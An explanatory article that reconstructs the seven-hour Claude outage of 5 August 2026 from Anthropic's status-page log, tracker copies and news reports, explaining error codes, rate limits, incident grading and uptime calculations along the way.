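# The Claude outage of 5 August 2026

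## Claude, how it answers a request, and what an outage is

On Wednesday 5 August 2026, four of the AI models that the American company Anthropic sells under the name Claude returned errors to many of their users. The four were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The problem lasted about seven hours.

Anthropic graded the event as minor in its public log, which is copied in Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026). In *Is Claude down for you?*, an Android Authority news item, McNeal (2026) used "degraded performance" in one paragraph and "outage" in the next. An outage, in the ordinary sense, is a period when a service fails wholly or partly for many of its users, so the word fits. "Degraded performance" has its own technical meaning. To see how both terms can describe the same morning, it helps to know what Anthropic sells, what happens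 to a request on its way to a model, and how a company fills in a status page.

### The models and the products

Anthropic trains large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, and sells them in classes that trade ability against speed and price. The Mythos class is the most capable. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes Mythos and Fable as the same underlying model, with Mythos offered to trusted organisations that do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, and Fable offered to the public with extra safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that screen requests and can decline them. Both versions went on sale on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, but Mythos 5 was sold only to approved customers in a programme called Project Glasswing. Most people who saw errors on 5 August were therefore probably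 using a model other than Mythos 5.

Opus is the class for demanding business tasks. Opus 5 was still new that week, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Sonnet is the general-purpose class for everyday work. Haiku is the fastest and cheapest class, and was the only one missing from Anthropic's list of affected models on 5 August.

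People seldom deal with a model directly. They use a product that sends requests to it. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) lists six:

- claude.ai, the chat service
- the Claude API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude
- Claude Code, a programming tool that can edit files and run commands
- Claude Cowork, which does similar work on office tasks
- the Claude Console, where developers manage their accounts
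- Claude for Government

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer types a question into Claude Code and chooses Opus 5. Claude Code passes the question to the API, which answers with a standard three-digit web status code. A 200 means success. Codes in the 400s usually point to a problem on the sender's side, and codes in the 500s to one on the server's. Anthropic documents these codes in detail but only outlines the systems behind them, so the order of the internal steps is partly inferred.

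The service first checks who is making the request. Software that calls the API sends a key, which is a long secret string. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* explains that a malformed, revoked or expired key produces a 401 error. A person who can't sign in to claude.ai may see only a message such as "There was an error logging you in". Login can fail for everybody while the models run normally. Two such faults occurred on 24 August 2026, lasting six and eight minutes, and both also stopped people from connecting Claude Code through a claude.ai subscription.

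Anthropic also limits each customer's use. Subscribers have a weekly allowance and, on most plans, a five-hour one. A subscriber who uses up either sees a message with the reset time. For API customers, Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* sets per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Tokens are the words or word fragments in which a model processes text. A customer who exceeds a limit gets a 429 error and the time to wait before trying again.

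The API enforces these limits with a token bucket (the name has nothing to do with tokens of text). The bucket holds up to B permits and refills at a steady rate, r. Each request uses up permits, so a customer can use at most B + rt of them in t seconds. A burst of requests can therefore fail even when the customer's average rate is low. For example, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the API may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second. If a program then sent twenty requests at once, most of them could fail, even though twenty is only a third of the minute's allowance.

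A request that passes these checks needs chips that hold the right model. Large models fill the memory of many chips and take time to load, so operators generally keep groups of servers ready for each model and route every request to a suitable group. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Routing among them can go wrong without any error message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to the older Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour, on 31 August 2025. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, the software engineer Kellogg (2025) read Anthropic's account to mean that very long requests have their own servers, that some ordinary requests had gone to the wrong servers, and that misrouted sessions tended to stay misrouted.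 Those users still got answers, but worse ones, so counting failed requests would not have revealed the fault.

If the chips running the chosen model can't take more requests, the API returns a 529 error with the message that it is overloaded. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Errors* adds that this can happen when traffic is high across all users. The distinction between a 529 and a 429 matters when interpreting users' complaints, because a 429 concerns one customer's own allowance, while a 529 reflects the state of the whole service. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's error messages, a 529 is not a usage limit and does not count against the user's quota. The guide advises switching to another model, because Anthropic tracks capacity (the number of requests the available chips can serve in a given time) separately for each model. Claude Code prompts the user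 to switch when one model is under particularly heavy load. The equivalent message in the chat service cites "unexpected capacity constraints" and includes a request to try again soon.

A 529 error is weak evidence about the cause of an outage. A service can run short of capacity because too many requests arrive or because a fault removes servers while traffic is normal, and the user would see the same code in either case. During a later failure, on 24 August, users saw the code in the Claude interface, and TNW's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not named overload as the root cause.

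Once the request has its chips, the trained model computes an answer, a process called inference. It works out a likely next token from all the text so far, appends it, and repeats. Fable 5 can produce up to 128,000 tokens for a single request, so one long answer can occupy its share of the hardware for minutes. A fault inside Anthropic's systems at this stage produces a 500 error, and a request that takes too long produces a 504. Claude Code waits ten minutes by default before it gives up on a request. It also retries most failures up to ten times before it shows an error, so by the time a programmer sees one, the request has usually been failing for a while.

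The API sends the answer in pieces as the model generates it, as Anthropic's *Streaming messages* describes. It sends its success code, 200, when the answer starts. If a server fails after that, the user gets only part of the answer, but a monitoring tool that counts only status codes would record a success. When the failure happens partway through a piece of text or an action, Claude Code keeps what has arrived and adds a notice that the response may be incomplete. It does not send the request again, because the model might already have ordered an action, such as running a command, and a second attempt could carry it out twice.

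When Fable 5's classifiers decline a request, the refusal looks like a failure, but the API returns a success code, 200. Refusals therefore do not count towards "elevated errors", Anthropic's phrase for a higher than usual share of failed requests. The phrase does not indicate how high the share is. Most people would notice little if 10% of requests failed, but would say Claude was down if 90% did.

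### Why some failures spread and others stay put

The products share the same models, so when a model fails, the products that use it are affected too. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Opus 5* (2026), the log entry for an incident on 26 July, lists five affected products: claude.ai, the Console, the API, Claude Code and Cowork. Someone who used three of them that morning might have thought there were three separate failures rather than one.

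Models, however, can fail one at a time, since each has its own capacity. On 17 August Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was working while Sonnet 5 was degraded. Anthropic's *Claude Status* (2026), a record of the status page on 22 September, shows Fable and Mythos back to normal success rates while errors still affected Opus 5. Fable and Mythos often appear together in these entries, as expected of two packages of the same model, but an entry of 14 August reports errors for Fable 5 alone. The two therefore probably do not share everything; only Fable has the classifiers, for example.

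Which models and products fail gives a rough idea of where the fault is. If one model fails in every product, the fault is probably in the servers for that model. If people cannot get into claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, as on 16 August, login is the likely cause. When four models fail at once, as on 5 August, it suggests a fault in something all four depend on, which could be many things. For the similar failure of 24 August, TNW listed a shared service, model routing and capacity as possible causes, and said that choosing among them would be speculation.

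Some Claude customers don't depend on Anthropic's own service, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude models through their clouds. A request sent that way goes to the cloud company's own entry point. When Claude Code runs on one of these clouds and hits a server error, it refers the user to that company's status page instead of Anthropic's. A company that buys Claude from Amazon may therefore keep working through an outage at claude.ai, or have an outage that does not appear in Anthropic's log.

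### How a status page works

Anthropic publishes its log at status.claude.com using Statuspage, a product from the software company Atlassian. According to Atlassian's *What is Statuspage?*, the tool does not monitor websites or servers itself. Information appears on the page only when someone at the company posts it or when software the company has connected does so. The page is therefore the company's own statement about its service, and readers do not see any measurements it may be based on.

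Each entry in the log is an incident, and each update is labelled with one of four stages. "Investigating" means the company knows of a problem and is looking for the cause. "Identified" means it believes it has found the cause, "monitoring" means a fix is in place and staff are watching the results, and "resolved" means the company considers the incident over. The Opus 5 incident of 26 July went through all four, at 09:17, 09:45, 10:34 and 10:44 UTC. The company can skip stages, as in an entry of 19 August that opens at "identified". The times show when updates were posted, and the problem itself may have started earlier.

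Separately from the stages, the company labels each product, or "component", as operational, under maintenance, in degraded performance, in partial outage or in major outage. Statuspage uses these labels to compute an overall grade for the incident, called its impact, by rules set out in Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations*. The labels are also used to calculate the uptime figure.

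Uptime is the share of a period in which a service is working: time working divided by total time. A service that is down for one hour in a hundred has an uptime of 99%. The difficulty is to decide what counts as down when some requests fail and others succeed. Statuspage settles it by label. In Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, a minute of major outage counts in full, a minute of partial outage counts as 30% of a minute, and degraded performance does not count at all, on the ground that a slow service is not technically down. With M minutes of major outage and P minutes of partial outage in a period of T minutes,

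uptime = 1 − (M + 0.3 × P) / T.

The label makes a large difference to the uptime figure. Pulsetic gives the length of the 5 August incident as 7 hours and 8 minutes, or 428 minutes. A status page displays 90 days, or 129,600 minutes. The last column of the table shows the 90-day uptime of a component with no other incidents.

| Label on the component | Grade if all affected components carry it | Grade if only some do | 90-day uptime after 428 minutes |
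|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | Minor | Minor | 100% |
| Partial outage | Major | Minor | 99.90% |
| Major outage | Critical | Major | 99.67% |

The grade does not depend on how long an incident lasts. A degradation is graded minor whether it lasts seven minutes or seven hours, and so is a partial outage confined to some of the affected components. The "minor" grade on 5 August therefore does not rule out a long and frustrating disruption that morning. The company can also override the grade manually and edit past downtime. Atlassian offers the editing feature for correcting honest mistakes, such as forgetting to close an incident, but readers of the page cannot easily tell edited figures from original ones.

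Some failures may never appear in the log. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* uses "service incident" only for disruptions that leave Claude unavailable or significantly degraded for all or most users. According to the same page, capacity constraints "are not outages" because the system is working normally under high demand, and the status page will not show them. Yet the Claude Code guide directs users who get repeated 529 errors to check the status page for capacity notices. The two pages are hard to reconcile, and a user whose request has just failed cannot tell which one applies. Anthropic decides when heavy demand becomes an incident and has not published its threshold.

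## Anthropic's own record of 5 August 2026

Anthropic staff opened an incident for the failure at 07:05 UTC on 5 August, which means it crossed the company's threshold for opening one, wherever that lies. They added three updates over the next seven hours and, in the early afternoon, opened a second incident for Opus 5 alone. The six notes total just over a hundred words and are Anthropic's whole public log for the day.

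The front page of that log covers only about two weeks. On 26 August, its entries went back only to the 12th (Anthropic, 2026). The older text survives on trackers, websites that copy the status pages of many companies. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) and Pulsetic give the same time, to the minute, for each update Anthropic posted to the main incident. Since both copied from Anthropic, the match shows that they copied accurately, but it does not confirm that Anthropic's times are correct.

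### The timeline

| UTC | US Eastern | Paris | Incident | Anthropic's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:05 | 03:05 | 09:05 | Multiple models | Identified: cause known, staff working on a fix |
| 09:13 | 05:13 | 11:13 | Multiple models | Identified: still working on a fix |
| 13:08 | 09:08 | 15:08 | Multiple models | Monitoring: fix deployed |
| 13:51 | 09:51 | 15:51 | Opus 5 | Identified: cause known, staff working on a fix |
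| 14:14 | 10:14 | 16:14 | Multiple models | Resolved |
| 14:34 | 10:34 | 16:34 | Opus 5 | Resolved |

The main incident took up most of the working day in Paris. In New York, it opened in the middle of the night, and Anthropic announced its fix around the start of the working day. Anthropic posted nothing to the log for almost four hours, from 09:13 to 13:08.

*Is Claude / Anthropic down?* by NoCrash, a service that checks Anthropic's status page every minute, lists the main incident as resolved at 07:08, three minutes after it opened. This is almost certainly an error in the tracker, because Anthropic was still working on a fix two hours later. NoCrash also lists the failure of all models on 29 July as lasting one minute, though Anthropic kept that incident open for 2 hours and 46 minutes.

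### The second incident

Anthropic opened the Opus 5 incident 43 minutes after announcing the fix for the main incident and 23 minutes before closing that incident. By the posted times, the Opus 5 incident lasted 43 minutes. Pingoru gives 42, IsDown's *Degraded performance for Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 44, and a duplicate IsDown page gives 47, perhaps because the trackers' software detected the changes at slightly different times.

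The overlap affects when the outage can be said to have ended. Anthropic marked the main incident, which covered Opus 5, as resolved at 14:14, but the other incident, about errors on Opus 5, was still open. Anthropic's log therefore doesn't show all four models clear until 14:34, and the two incidents together span 7 hours and 29 minutes.

Anthropic did not explain how the two were related. Perhaps the fix worked for the other three models but not fully for Opus 5, and staff gave the remaining trouble its own entry. Or Opus 5 may have recovered and then failed again for a different reason. The new entry started at "identified", with no investigation stage, which fits the first explanation slightly better because staff would already have known the cause. According to a summary on IsDown's page, marked as AI-generated, Anthropic implemented a fix for Opus 5. In its own two notes, Anthropic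 reported only that staff were working on a fix and, later, that the incident was over.

McNeal published the Android Authority item at 13:58 UTC, seven minutes after the Opus 5 entry appeared, and described both incidents. An update at 16:07 UTC, an hour and a half after Anthropic's last note, added that all affected models were back online, according to the status page. The time of that update does not establish when the models recovered.

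### When the errors began and ended

McNeal, citing the status page, put the start of the outage at around 3 a.m. Eastern time. That matches Anthropic's first note, but the errors probably began earlier, because Anthropic had identified a cause by 07:05 and must have noticed and investigated the problem before then.

Opening at "identified" was unusual. Of the 25 incidents that Pingoru lists in detail from 16 July to 13 August, 22 opened at "investigating". The exceptions were a sign-in fault on 16 July and both incidents on 5 August.

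How much earlier the errors began is anyone's guess, because the delay before a first note varies so much. On 21 July it was seven minutes. On 3 February, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), users had been getting errors for 54 minutes when Anthropic posted that it was investigating. A much longer delay came nine days after the August outage, when Anthropic opened an incident at "identified" at 23:57 and later dated the start of the impact to 20:00. (A separate short fault early that evening may account for part of the gap.)

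The end time is just as uncertain, and the outage may have been shorter than it looks from the log. Anthropic kept the incident of 21 July open for 2 hours and 43 minutes, but in its closing note it wrote that the errors lasted from 15:28 to 16:26, which is 58 minutes. It announced the fix at 17:07, 41 minutes after the errors ended. If staff were as slow to post on 5 August, most users may have had a working service some time before 13:08. However, staff wrote at 13:08 that they were "monitoring for recovery", which is weak evidence that recovery was not yet complete.

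Neither incident of 5 August has a closing note that states a window of impact. "About seven hours" is therefore the length of a log entry, and the errors may have lasted a shorter or longer time. Anthropic's closing notes often do state a window, as in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), the page for the failure of 24 August, and by mid-November Anthropic (2026) was including one in many of its entries. These windows can contain mistakes. The note for 29 July has the errors ending at "1:26 PT / 21:26 UTC", two times that are an hour apart, but even a window with such a mistake is better than none.

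The notes also omit the error rate, the number of users affected and any description of the cause that staff had identified. Without an error rate, a reader cannot tell whether one request in twenty failed or nearly all of them did, or whether the rate held steady through the day.

Copies of the 07:05 note differ on which models were affected. Pingoru's copy lists Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5. Pulsetic's copy, which has the same timestamp, also lists Sonnet 5, in the awkward phrase "and Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5". Anthropic most likely added Sonnet 5 to the end of the list later without changing the timestamp. McNeal's article names all four models, so Anthropic had probably made the change by 13:58. Sonnet 5 may have started to fail after the others, or staff may have forgotten to list it at first.

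### How seven hours of errors can be "minor"

Anthropic graded both incidents of 5 August as minor. The grade follows from the product labels, not from the length of the incident. Pingoru lists four products for the main incident: claude.ai, the Claude API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Unless somebody set the grade by hand, staff either labelled all four as degraded or labelled some, but not all, as partial outages, and they labelled none as a major outage.

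The incident's title, "Degraded performance of multiple models", does not show which of these it was, because a title is separate from the labels. Only the partial outages would have reduced Anthropic's published uptime.

Moreover, the status page labels products but not individual models. If every request to Opus 5 failed while Haiku 4.5 ran normally, a customer who relied on Opus 5 would have no service, but it would still be fair to call claude.ai degraded because people could use it with another model. On 12 June Anthropic suspended all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, yet IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists that entry as minor too.

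The grade is therefore compatible with either a complete failure of the four models or a low rate of errors that many people never noticed. Anthropic graded the two longest of Pingoru's 25 incidents, on 5 August and 17 July, as minor, while the eight it graded major or critical each lasted less than three hours. The 17 July incident lasted 5 hours and 33 minutes and affected Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Pulsetic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) records a critical incident on 16 August that lasted 35 minutes. Engineers may repair total failures faster because they are more urgent and easier to trace than partial ones.

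The grade offers one weak clue about severity. On 25 July Anthropic reported errors on Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, also four models and in the same four products, and graded that incident as major although it lasted only 64 minutes. If staff graded both incidents by the same standard, a smaller share of requests probably failed on 5 August than on 25 July. This is the best reason in the log for thinking that many requests still succeeded on 5 August. But Anthropic has not published a standard for its grades, and staff may have judged the two incidents differently.

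### The incidents of 3 and 4 August

Anthropic had already logged five incidents in the two days before.

| Date | Opened (UTC) | Resolved (UTC) | Affected | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 12:52 | 14:17 | Multiple models | Minor |
| 3 August | 15:13 | 15:29 | Sonnet 5 | Minor |
| 4 August | 06:16 | 06:55 | Sonnet 5 | Minor |
| 4 August | 11:27 | 11:52 | Sonnet 5 | Minor |
| 4 August | 20:48 | 21:59 | Many models, and logins | Major |

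Pingoru lists four of the five incidents. The other, from the early morning of 4 August, is in IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). The five were open for just under four hours in total, and the main incident of 5 August lasted nearly twice that.

The three incidents on Sonnet 5 were brief. On 3 August the error rate returned to normal by 15:20, seven minutes after Anthropic's first note. On 4 August staff put a fix in place after 12 minutes in the morning incident and 10 minutes in the second, and spent the rest of each incident monitoring the results.

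The last incident of 4 August was more serious. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), some users could not log in to claude.ai, or to Claude Code through OAuth, a standard way to sign in to one program with an account from another. Some also got errors when sending requests to models. By 21:04 Anthropic had seen success rates recover, and it closed the incident 55 minutes later.

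Anthropic's notes contain no evidence that the service had been weakening over the two days before the outage. Anthropic did not mention the earlier incidents in its notes of 5 August, and it had marked all of those incidents as resolved. The first note on the 5th came nine hours after the last closing note on the 4th.

Closeness in time is also weak evidence of a shared cause, because incidents were so common that summer. Pingoru counts 44 in July, or about four every three days. Seven in three days is above that rate, but Pingoru also lists seven on 21 and 22 July alone. A shared cause is still possible, such as a fault that staff had patched but not removed, and Anthropic may know of one.

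But the details don't fit that story well. The incident on the evening of the 4th involved logins, and Anthropic reported no login trouble on the 5th. Sonnet 5, the model that had kept failing on its own, appears to have been missing from Anthropic's first list on the morning of the 5th.

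## What users and reporters saw that day

*Panne Claude*, a news item in the French edition of the technology site Tom's Guide, reported that Claude worked on a request for a long time and then refused to answer it (Douïeb, 2026). The message on the screen cited unexpected capacity constraints and asked the user to try again later. Anthropic's notes of 5 August do not describe what users saw after sending Claude a message.

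The file name of Douïeb's screenshot contains the date and the digits 145257. If that is the time in Paris, Douïeb took it at 12:52 UTC, five minutes before the article appeared and a quarter of an hour before Anthropic announced its fix. In that case, the chat service was still failing for at least one person almost six hours after the incident opened.

One failed request is weak evidence of how many others failed. Even if only one request in ten was failing, a reporter could have hit an error on the first try, and a reporter whose test worked might not have mentioned it. Douïeb did not name the model or mention a second attempt. The article also quotes Anthropic's first note with all four models in it, so Anthropic had added Sonnet 5 to the list by 13:00 UTC, when Tom's Guide last edited the page. That is an hour earlier than McNeal's article shows.

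Claude showed the same message during other incidents. *Anthropic's Claude goes offline in major outage due to 'capacity constraints'* (Cabral, 2026) quoted the English version from the outage of 2 June. Users that day could log in and send a question. They first saw a note thanking them for their patience, then the refusal about three minutes later. This may be the kind of wait that Douïeb described. The AI-generated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across all models* (2026) mentions capacity errors on 29 July, when every Claude model was affected. The message can therefore appear when only some models are failing or when all are.

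### Five news items in an hour and a half

Between 12:32 and 13:58 UTC, news sites in four countries published items about the outage. The earliest was *Panne chez Anthropic*, on the French site Numerama, in which Baba Aissa (2026) wrote that reports were exploding on Downdetector, where people can report that a service isn't working for them. Users were getting error messages and slow responses. Baba Aissa added that "this time" Anthropic's status page confirmed the problem, which suggests that complaints had risen before without a matching entry on the page.

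At 12:55, two minutes before Douïeb's article, the Brazilian site Canaltech published *Claude caiu?* (Fischer, 2026). Fischer reported trouble with the website, the app and the API, and gave the only national count for the day, more than 127 Downdetector reports in Brazil in the early morning. Fischer also noted that reports were rising on Downdetector's American site but gave no figure.

Haberler's Turkish article, *Claude çöktü mü, Claude AI problem mi var 5 Ağustos Çarşamba?* (2026), appeared at 13:22, after Anthropic had announced its fix. It describes slowness and errors "from time to time" and a rise in searches asking whether Claude had crashed. It is weak evidence because its headline is worded as one of those searches and the article leaves open whether there was a general outage. McNeal published last, relying on the status page and reporting no test or count.

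All five items appeared more than five hours into the incident, but their timing doesn't show that the errors got worse around midday UTC. At 12:30 UTC, it was 8:30 a.m. in New York and 9:30 a.m. in São Paulo. People there were starting work, so complaints would have risen even if the error rate had stayed the same since dawn.

The French timing is harder to explain that way. French offices had been open all morning, and if most requests had failed from nine o'clock local time, a French technology site would probably have covered it before 14:32. This suggests the failure was patchy in the European morning, but the evidence is weak, partly because August is a slow month in French newsrooms.

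### How complaints become an outage signal

Trackers such as Downdetector count problem reports from users, so they do not need access to Anthropic's systems. A user presses a button to report a problem and usually picks a category, such as login or the app. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* describes how one smaller tracker adds public social media posts to the anonymous reports and compares the total with what is normal for the time of day and the region. Such sites identify an outage when complaints suddenly rise well above the usual level.

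The method can be fast. Anthropic later dated the start of the errors on 24 August to 04:50 UTC and posted its first note at 05:06. Outage.Report lists a social media post asking whether Claude was down from about 04:56, and a report from a user in Utah from about 04:58. (The page gives only the age of each item, but one post mentions the time in Mexico, which dates the rest.)

Similar evidence could help settle when the errors began on 5 August, but the trackers Pulsetic and IsDown did not provide it. Pulsetic's entry has a field for how early it detected the problem, but the field is blank. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026), about an incident on 25 February, includes a note that users' reports had started 39 minutes before the official one. IsDown attached no such note to the main incident of 5 August. Perhaps no early burst occurred, or perhaps neither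 company measured it.

Complaint counts depend heavily on the time of day and also on the country, as well as on the number of failures. It was night across the Americas when Anthropic opened the main incident, so few people there were awake to complain. Downdetector runs separate national sites, and reporters usually quote the one for their own readers. Fischer's 127 reports exclude everyone in Europe, where the outage fell in working hours.

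Press coverage can raise the number of reports, because an article about an outage sends readers to a tracker, where some of them file a report. The next article then cites the higher number. Reporters also tend to treat the number of reports as the number of people affected. Kanchwala, in *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*, counted about 1,500 reports in the United States and India together on 24 August. Thousands of people may well have had trouble that day, since most people never file a report, but 1,500 reports are not enough to establish that.

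Users can also get the details wrong. According to Kanchwala, several posts about that outage mentioned a "429 overloaded" error, but the code for overload is 529.

The largest gap concerns the API. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on August 24, 2026* (2026) describes an automated process that calls Claude on a schedule, gets nothing back and fails silently while its owner is asleep or in a meeting. NoCrash sells alerts for this problem, but the point is sound. Someone using another company's app may not know that it runs on Claude, and would complain about the app instead.

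A company whose product stopped working on 5 August could have lost thousands of requests without adding one report to any tracker. The available breakdowns of complaints from other days are consistent with this. On 29 July, only 4% of Outage.Report's complaints concerned API errors. In Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API*, 41% of the Downdetector complaints on 24 August concerned Claude Code, 31% the chat service and 19% the app, which leaves at most 9% for everything else, including API errors.

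### What the trackers recorded

Pulsetic shows a peak of 85 user reports an hour for the main incident of 5 August. Its total was probably well below 600, which is roughly what that rate would have produced over the whole 7 hours and 8 minutes. Pulsetic does not explain in the entry where its reports come from. They are probably only some of the complaints filed worldwide, since Downdetector had more than 127 from Brazil alone by 12:55.

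As of 24 August, Outage.Report had no entry for 5 August, and its history went straight from 29 July to 16 August. The site logged an event in July with nine reports, so a policy of ignoring small events does not explain the gap. The table compares the site's entries with four incidents in Anthropic's log.

| Date | Length and grade in Anthropic's log | Outage.Report's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 5 h 33 min, minor | 9 reports in 14 minutes |
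| 29 July | 2 h 46 min, major | 179 reports in 2 h 1 min |
| 5 August | 7 h 8 min, minor | None |
| 16 August | 35 min, critical | 86 reports in 38 minutes |

The two longest incidents drew the fewest reports. The nine reports of 17 July may belong to another fault, because they came in one short burst at 18:36 UTC. Using a single tracker avoids comparing sites of different sizes, but this one is so small that it could easily miss a real disruption. About forty minutes into the errors of 24 August, it showed one user report for the previous 24 hours and a handful of social media posts. Downdetector eventually recorded more than 1,300 American reports of the same outage.

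Downdetector's figures give a better sense of scale, though reporters quoted them for different countries and periods. Tom's Guide's *Claude was down* (2026) puts the peak on 25 March at around 4,000 reports. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Down Again; At Least 10,000 Users Are Experiencing Issues* gives the largest number, for 25 February, but takes it from another news site. Anthropic graded an incident that day as minor, so a minor grade can coincide with many complaints.

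Fischer's figure of 127 can't be fairly compared with those much larger numbers, because Brazil had only just started its working day when Fischer wrote. The closest match is India on 24 August, where Kanchwala reported just over 180 complaints during an outage in the late morning and around lunchtime. By that standard, the two outages were similar in scale.

American report counts would be the best way to compare the outages of 5 and 24 August, but the count for 5 August is missing. The 1,300 reports on 24 August came in the middle of the night on the East Coast and late in the evening on the West Coast. The 5 August outage ran into the East Coast's working morning, when a failure of the same severity should have produced more reports. Fischer mentioned only a rising trend, and McNeal, writing for American readers at 9:58 a.m. Eastern time, gave no number. If Americans had filed thousands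 of reports by then, McNeal would have had an obvious reason to say so. The 5 August outage was therefore probably milder for American users, but this inference rests largely on what the two reporters left out.

### Why a long partial failure can leave a faint trace

A tracker compares complaints in a short window, perhaps fifteen minutes, with the usual level. Suppose that N people use Claude in that window, that each request fails with probability p, and that a user tries n times before giving up. If the attempts fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is pⁿ. Let q be the share of people left without an answer who then file a report, and b the usual number of complaints. The expected number of reports is then

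R = b + N × q × pⁿ.

In an invented example, a service has 100,000 users, an outage tracker normally receives 20 complaints per window, and one in every 500 people who get no answer reports it. If every request fails, retrying doesn't help, and the tracker receives about 220 reports. If 30% of requests fail and people try three times, only 2.7% of users get no answer, and the tracker receives about 25 reports. A tracker that raises an alarm at double the usual level would detect the total failure immediately but miss the partial one.

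The formula does not include the length of the outage. Seven hours contain 28 such windows. In the example, no single window of the partial failure would look alarming, but users would give up about 75,000 times across all 28, counting each user once for every window in which they gave up. That is nearly as many as in a total failure lasting one window.

In real outages, failures cluster, so someone whose first request fails is more likely than average to have another fail, and the difference between the two cases is smaller than in the example. But other things widen it. People who have already complained seldom do so every hour, and some find a way around the problem, as they could on 5 August by switching to Haiku 4.5. Claude Code retries most failed requests automatically, so a programmer may have experienced a moderate error rate as slowness. Both Baba Aissa and Haberler mentioned slow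 responses.

A weak signal on the trackers is therefore to be expected from a long partial failure. It would also fit a failure that was severe only briefly during the seven hours, at a time when few people were likely to report it.

### "Large-scale" and "7.5 hours"

The phrase "large-scale outage" translates Douïeb's "panne de grande ampleur". It fits the breadth of the failure, which affected four models and the products that use them, with reporters describing trouble in France, Brazil and Turkey as well as the United States. But it goes beyond the evidence if it is taken to describe severity. Douïeb's opening sentence says Claude could no longer answer users' requests, but the article supports only the claim that many users were getting no answers. Baba Aissa's headline, which says Claude was inaccessible "for many users", is closer to what the reports show.

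The Chinese technology site 36Kr described 7.5 hours without recovery. Anthropic's two incidents together span 7 hours and 29 minutes, and the errors probably began slightly before its first note, so an Opus 5 user could have been getting errors, at least now and then, for 7.5 hours. "Without recovery" is too strong for the other three models, because Anthropic had closed their incident by then.

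## How often Claude fails: incident logs and uptime figures

Anthropic opened 26 incidents in August 2026, about five every six days, and the main incident of 5 August stayed open the longest. The table combines Anthropic's log, which survives for 12 to 26 August, with the trackers' copies. Most rows come from Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which omits five incidents, including the large failure of 24 August. Those five come from Anthropic's log, IsDown, NoCrash and Pulsetic's *Degraded performance for multiple models* (2026).

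| Opened (August, UTC) | Time open | Affected | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 12:52 | 1 h 24 min | Multiple models | Minor |
| 3, 15:13 | 15 min | Sonnet 5 | Minor |
| 4, 06:16 | 39 min | Sonnet 5 | Minor |
| 4, 11:27 | 24 min | Sonnet 5 | Minor |
| 4, 20:48 | 1 h 11 min | Many models, and logins | Major |
| **5, 07:05** | **7 h 8 min** | **Four models** | **Minor** |
| 5, 13:51 | 42 min | Opus 5 | Minor |
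| 12, 13:50 | 4 h 16 min | Multiple models, mainly Fable 5 | Minor |
| 13, 14:33 | 1 h 34 min | Mythos 5, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 | Major |
| 14, 00:36 | 14 min | Claude Code on the web | Minor |
| 14, 07:58 | 2 h 55 min | The status page itself | Notice |
| 14, 20:30 | 1 h 28 min | API, Claude Code, Cowork | Major |
| 14, 23:57 | 30 min | Fable 5 | Major |
| 16, 21:58 | 35 min | Logins, then most products | Critical |
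| 16, 22:07 | 19 min | Most products | Major |
| 17, 13:56 | 1 h 32 min | Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Minor |
| 18, 16:20 | 2 h 41 min | Many models, then Opus 5 | Minor |
| 19, 09:42 | 1 h 19 min | Opus 5, Haiku 4.5 | Minor |
| 20, 18:32 | 28 min | Google connectors | Minor |
| 20, 19:16 | 26 min | Some models | Major |
| 24, 05:06 | 3 h 24 min | Multiple models | Major |
| 24, 17:12 | 3 min | Logins | Minor |
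| 24, 20:11 | 14 min | Logins | Minor |
| 28, 17:22 | 2 h 59 min | Claude Code, Cowork | Major |
| 31, 17:23 | 29 min | Chats on claude.ai | Minor |
| 31, 19:21 | 1 h 14 min | Claude Code on the web, Slack | Minor |

The second entry for 16 August is probably a duplicate, because it overlaps the first completely and no longer appeared in Anthropic's log by 26 August.

Otherwise the table looks complete. Pingoru's summary for August also lists 26 incidents, and says at least one was open for a total of 38 hours. The lengths above add up to 37.9 hours once overlaps are removed. Pingoru therefore seems to include the five missing incidents in its totals but not in its list.

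The main incident on 5 August was open nearly three hours longer than the next longest, on 12 August, and more than seven times as long as the median incident, which lasted 57 minutes. The two incidents on 5 August account for a fifth of the month's 38 hours of incident time.

These figures show how long log entries stayed open, and the problems could be much shorter or longer. On the evening of 14 August, Anthropic left one entry open for an hour and a half over errors that had lasted 24 minutes. Its entry for Fable 5 that night was open for half an hour but covered more than four hours of problems. On 31 August, the problems with Claude Code on the web had ended five minutes before staff opened the incident.

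Despite this problem, the 5 August outage was probably still the longest of the month. That holds if its errors lasted more than about four and a quarter hours, and Douïeb's screenshot suggests that requests were still failing after almost six hours.

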